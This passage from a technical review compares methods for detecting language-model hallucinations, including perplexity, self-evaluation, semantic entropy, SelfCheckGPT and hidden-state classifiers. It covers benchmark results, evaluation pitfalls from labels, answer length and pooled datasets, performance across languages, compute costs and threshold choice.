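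The rate of shared errors probably varies widely by subject. Mancoridis and Hitzig cite several studies in which leading models made highly correlated mistakes, and Chauhan warns that all the judges in the DECK test may share misconceptions from web text. An average gain in AUROC doesn't show how often models share errors, because it combines unanimous errors with errors that resampling would have caught anyway. A user can estimate the rate by collecting known false answers that the first model repeats and counting how many the second model repeats too.

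### Evidence from outside the models

The register's entry doesn't depend on the model's training data, so it can show that Uppsala is wrong however often the model repeats it. But this works only where such evidence exists. If an accurate register covers 30% of the people in the 1,000 answers, and the errors are spread evenly, it can expose only 30 of the 100 false answers. In practice it might expose fewer, because errors are concentrated among obscure people. For the other answers, the checker still has only the models' outputs. If a question has no answer, as in the SelfAware set, searching won't find one, so the system has to recognise this and decline to answer.

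## How the methods compare on shared tests, and what they cost

Most studies of detectors use their own models, questions and labels, so an AUROC of 0.79 in one study isn't necessarily better than 0.71 in another. To compare detectors fairly, Li and colleagues gave 16 of them the same answers to score in OpenHalDet, using 17 datasets ranging from trivia and summaries to mathematics, programming and tool use. Four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters generated the answers. Detectors that compare samples all used the same five extra answers per question.

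The table gives the average AUROC over all datasets for each level of access, and for the best single method at that level.

| | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box average | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Gray-box average | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| White-box average | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Best black-box | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
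| Best gray-box | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Best white-box | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

On average, methods that use hidden states scored barely higher than those that use token probabilities, because several white-box methods did poorly. The best white-box methods, SAPLMA and MIND, led by four to six points. But Li and colleagues trained both on labelled answers from the same dataset as the test questions. The black-box and gray-box methods had no training, so part of the lead may come from the labels.

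### Results by task

Averaging the published scores over the four models gives:

| Task | SelfCheckGPT, NLI | Semantic entropy | Perplexity | Self-evaluation | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Answers from retrieved text | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Summaries | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Mathematics | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
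| Science problems | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Programming | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Tool use | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Multilingual reading | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

Perplexity needs only the token probabilities of the answer itself. On question answering, it matched or beat every black-box and gray-box method that draws extra samples, with all four models. Sampling did better on summaries and science problems. On the science problems, a score based on the average log-likelihood of the samples reached 0.71.

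Self-evaluation, in which the model judges its own answer, requires one extra call to the model. It was the best of the methods that don't use hidden states on three of the eight tasks (question answering, mathematics and programming), but performed close to random guessing on the multilingual task.

Li and colleagues also ran Llama 3.3 70B on seven of the datasets. SelfCheckGPT's embedding variant averaged 0.67 with this model, compared with 0.74 with Llama 3.1 8B on the same seven. Perplexity's score fell only from 0.74 to 0.72. This fits the idea that larger models repeat their errors more consistently, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

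### Why semantic entropy did badly

Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.66 on question answering, depending on the model, whereas Farquhar and colleagues had reported an average of 0.79. On mathematics, the method was barely better than guessing for both Llama models.

Five samples may be too few. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten, and Bouchard and Chauhan drew 15 plus the original answer. Bouchard and Chauhan's count-based version reached 0.88 on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems. In OpenHalDet, semantic entropy scored between 0.50 and 0.69 on the same set. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) found almost no difference between 10, 15 and 20 samples, but they didn't test five.

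The number of samples can't be the whole explanation, because other methods did better with the same five samples. On TriviaQA with Llama 3.1 8B, SelfCheckGPT's NLI variant had an AUROC of 0.92 and semantic entropy had 0.71.

Li and colleagues also replaced the usual DeBERTa entailment model with RoBERTa because DeBERTa didn't work in their software environment. This could have hurt semantic entropy more than SelfCheckGPT, which also used RoBERTa and did well on trivia. SelfCheckGPT uses a graded probability of contradiction, but semantic entropy requires a yes-or-no decision in each direction, and one wrong decision can split or merge groups.

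The weighting of the samples is another possible cause. The benchmark's version weights each sample by its likelihood, and the description doesn't mention dividing the log-likelihood by length, as Farquhar and colleagues did. If the log-likelihoods are totals, small differences in length can determine the result. Suppose two contradictory samples have total log-likelihoods of −20 and −25. The first then gets 99.3% of the weight, and the entropy is 0.04, compared with 0.69 if both samples count equally. The effect would be strongest for long answers, such as those to the mathematics problems, where the models wrote out their reasoning.

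The benchmark has no runs that separate these causes, so its result is only weak evidence against semantic entropy itself. It is still a reason to check an implementation of the method carefully.

### Limits of the benchmark

Li and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to label every answer as correct, hallucinated or an abstention by comparing it with reference answers. They did this even for programs, where running tests would be more reliable. They then excluded the abstentions, so the scores don't show how a detector performs on a model that often declines to answer. They also caution that the results may not apply to commercial models or very long texts.

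If a detector gave higher risk scores to true answers than to false ones in a test, the evaluation reversed its scores, so no published AUROC is below 0.5. A user without labels can't make that correction. The reversal also inflates the AUROC of useless detectors on small datasets. The HumanEval programming test had only 33 answers for Llama 3.2 3B, so random guessing would average about 0.59 after the reversal. The 95% confidence interval for perplexity's AUROC ran from 0.30 to 0.77 on that test, but was less than 0.04 wide on TriviaQA, which had 1,964 answers.

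Some of the published numbers also look wrong. With Qwen3 8B, the score based on the samples' log-likelihoods is identical to the perplexity score on 13 of the 17 datasets. The software uses the single answer when it lacks the samples' likelihoods, which would explain this. HaloScope, a white-box method, has the same score for both Llama models on nine datasets, probably because of an error. Differences of one or two points between methods therefore mean little.

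### How labels and length distort scores

Many studies automatically label answers by their word overlap with a reference, for example using ROUGE-L. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) proved that AUROC rankings are distorted when the labels and the detector share a bias, the main example being a bias related to answer length.

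Suppose the reference answer for Mara Lindqvist's birth year is "1886". The answer "1886" has a ROUGE-L score of 1, but "Mara Lindqvist was born in 1886" scores only 0.29, because five of its six words aren't in the reference. A threshold of 0.3 would label the full sentence wrong. The sentence also has a lower total probability than the year alone, so a detector based on total probability would flag it. The evaluation would then count this flag as a correctly detected error, even though the answer is right.

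Santilli and colleagues tested seven ways of labelling answers across eight detectors, four models and four datasets. Labels from a language model were the least biased by length, which supports OpenHalDet's choice of GPT-4o-mini over word overlap. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares detectors under ROUGE labels and language-model labels, and reports consistent length patterns in the HaluEval dataset.

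One remedy is to compare answers of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) does this for an external judge. When the outputs were sorted by length and split into quarters, the judge's AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.97 in each quarter. It was 0.80 for the longest tenth, which had only 31 outputs. The base rate rose from 45% in the shortest quarter to 70% in the longest, so length alone would have partly predicted the label.

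Mixing datasets can distort scores even more. Cherif compared six methods on 600 answers from four small models and pooled the answers from three question sets:

| Method | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|
| Self-evaluation | 0.69 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.64 |
| NLI | 0.58 |
| Semantic entropy, reversed | 0.53 |
| Language model as judge, reversed | 0.51 |
| Retrieval and NLI, reversed | 0.45 |

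Cherif reversed the scores of the last three methods because they tended to rate true answers as riskier than false ones. This lowered the retrieval method's result on the pooled answers, which would have been 0.55 in the original direction.

The error rates in the three sets were 93%, 74% and 2.5%. A detector that ignored the answers and only recognised which set a question came from would have had a pooled AUROC of 0.91, far higher than any of the six methods achieved. The scores for each set are therefore more informative than the pooled ones. Self-evaluation had an AUROC of 0.71 on the first set, 0.56 on the second and 0.72 on the third, where only five of the 200 answers were false.

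### What combining signals adds

Bouchard and Chauhan tested a simple way to combine detectors, which they also offer in a software toolkit called uqlm. Each detector k gives the answer a confidence score sₖ between 0 and 1, and the ensemble takes a weighted average:

s(y) = Σₖ wₖ sₖ(y)

The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The software tunes them, and optionally the threshold, for the best results on a set of labelled answers.

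The tests used 1,000 questions from each of six datasets and two old models, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. With Gemini, the ensemble ranked first or second by AUROC on four of the six datasets. Its F1 for identifying correct answers was higher than the best black-box score's on only one dataset (0.62 against 0.58), equal on two and slightly lower on three. The ensemble's main benefit is protection against choosing a bad single score, because the best one differed between datasets and a user wouldn't know it in advance. For example, the lowest token probability did very well on NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, but poorly on school mathematics.

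An ensemble can't make up for a signal that all its components lack. For Lindqvist's false birthplace, agreement among samples gives a confidence of 1 and the token probability gives 0.999, so every weighted average of the two is at least 0.999. Suppose the ensemble also includes a judge with independent knowledge, which gives both false claims 0 and the true claim about the bridge 1. With weights of 0.35 for agreement, 0.35 for token probability and 0.3 for the judge, the birthplace gets 0.70. If the bridge claim's agreement and token probability are both 0.8, it gets 0.86 and ranks above the birthplace, but only because the judge scored them correctly.

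Judges did badly in this study. The best one had an AUROC of 0.51 on SVAMP, whereas self-evaluation in OpenHalDet scored between 0.73 and nearly 1 on the same dataset. The older models may partly explain the difference. The judges could also give only three verdicts (correct, incorrect or unsure), which leaves many answers tied, while OpenHalDet used the probability of the verdict.

### Other languages

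Most of these tests are in English. Datta and colleagues tested four open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. For questions about the capitals of countries and regions, the averages were:

| | English | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 77% | 64% | 32% | 28% | 26% |
| AUROC, SelfCheckGPT (word counts) | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
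| AUROC, classifier on hidden states | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

Accuracy fell sharply, but the detectors' scores fell only a few points. Datta and colleagues conclude that detectors are fairly robust in languages with little training data. On multiple-choice exam questions, though, the scores had little room to fall, since SelfCheckGPT averaged only 0.58 to 0.59 in English.

Some of the drop may also come from the labels. An answer counted as correct only if it contained the reference text, so a different Bengali spelling of Kingstown counted as a hallucination. In a manual check, this rule was right for more than 95% of English answers and more than 88% of those in other languages.

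A stable AUROC across languages doesn't make the unflagged answers equally reliable. Suppose a detector catches 60% of false answers and flags 20% of true ones in both English and Urdu. Of the answers it lets through, 13% would be false in English and 59% in Urdu, because more of the Urdu answers are false to begin with.

The hidden-state classifiers also need training data in the right language. A related classifier that uses attention outputs averaged 0.70 on the Urdu capitals when trained on Urdu and 0.52 when trained on English. SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy need no such training, but their thresholds may still have to change.

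### Model calls for an answer with 20 claims

The cost of a method depends on what it has to generate, compare and look up. The table counts this for an answer of 400 tokens with 20 claims, under these assumptions:

- one call splits the answer into claims, for methods that need this;
- each prompted check covers one claim, against one sample or source;
- the source is short enough to check in one piece;
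- simple search uses each claim as its own query.

| Method | Full-length samples | Other model calls | NLI comparisons | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the whole answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-evaluation of the whole answer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten samples, NLI check | 10 | 1 | 200 | 0 |
| Ten samples, prompted check | 10 | 201 | 0 | 0 |
| Semantic entropy for each claim | 0 | 381 | 720 or more | 0 |
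| Given source, NLI check | 0 | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Given source, prompted check | 0 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| One search per claim, prompted check | 0 | 21 | 0 | 20 |
| SAFE, at most | 0 | 161 | 0 | 100 |

The semantic entropy row follows Farquhar and colleagues' procedure, with 20 calls to write questions and 18 short answers per claim. Calls in different rows take different amounts of compute. A full-length sample here is 400 tokens, while a verdict can be a single word, though the model also has to read the source or the search results. An NLI comparison uses a much smaller network.

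Li and colleagues timed their detectors on one graphics card with the 3-billion-parameter Llama. For up to 100 answers, perplexity took 4.5 seconds, asking the model to state its confidence took 11, and self-evaluation took 174. Most methods with five samples took 434 to 444 seconds, nearly a hundred times as long as perplexity. The table lists only 5.1 seconds for SAR, which also needs five samples, so that figure must exclude the time spent generating the samples.

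Those samples were short, totaling 224 tokens per question. At the same speed, ten samples of 400 tokens would take about 78 seconds if the model generated them one after another. Generating them in parallel could cut the wait to about eight seconds, but a commercial service would still charge for all 4,000 tokens.

Checking claims against a given source can be much cheaper. At the prices in the MiniCheck paper, checking 20 claims would cost about 16 cents with GPT-4 and less than a tenth of a cent with the small model. HaluGate adds a median of 76 milliseconds. Searching for every claim is slow. VeriScore takes about 100 seconds for a response with 23 claims, and the faster version takes roughly 15 seconds.

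A system can also reserve the checks that need more compute for risky answers. Cherif proposes sending 40% of answers to an NLI model and the rest to methods that draw five samples, which cuts the average from five model passes to three. The estimated AUROC of 0.63 is a weighted average of the three methods' AUROCs. The true figure could be quite different, because answers scored by different methods also have to be ranked against each other. Cherif's count also leaves out the compute used for retrieval, since it includes only passes through the language model.

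### Why AUROC doesn't predict how many errors disappear

AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a deployed system uses one, often at a low false-alarm rate, where two detectors with the same AUROC can differ greatly. Suppose detector A scores 40% of false answers as riskier than every true answer and ranks the rest at random. Detector B scores 40% of true answers as less risky than every false answer and also ranks the rest at random. Both have an AUROC of 0.70, but with no false alarms allowed, A catches 40% of false answers and B catches almost none.

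Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers are false and the operator accepts false alarms on 5% of the 900 true ones, or 45 answers. Detector A catches 43 false answers and detector B catches eight. A detector based on disagreement may resemble A if many errors vary between samples and the rest are the same in every sample.

The number of errors removed also depends on what the system does with flagged answers. If it withholds them, 57 false answers remain with detector A and 92 with B. Suppose it instead rewrites them, fixing 57.6% of the false ones and introducing an error into 3% of the true ones, as in the pipeline of Varshney and colleagues. About 77 false answers then remain with A and 97 with B.

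Thresholds don't transfer well either. Cherif chose the threshold with the best F1 on one question set and applied it to another. Thresholds chosen on a set with 74% errors had an average F1 of 0.85 on a set with 93% errors, where flagging every answer would have scored 0.96. On a set with 2.5% errors, the same thresholds had an F1 of 0.06, about the same as flagging every answer.

An operator therefore needs labelled answers to its own users' questions to choose a threshold and measure how many false answers the detector catches and how many true ones it flags. Several hundred answers may not be enough if errors are rare. With an error rate of 2.5%, 400 answers contain about ten errors. If the detector catches seven of them, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from roughly 40% to 90%.
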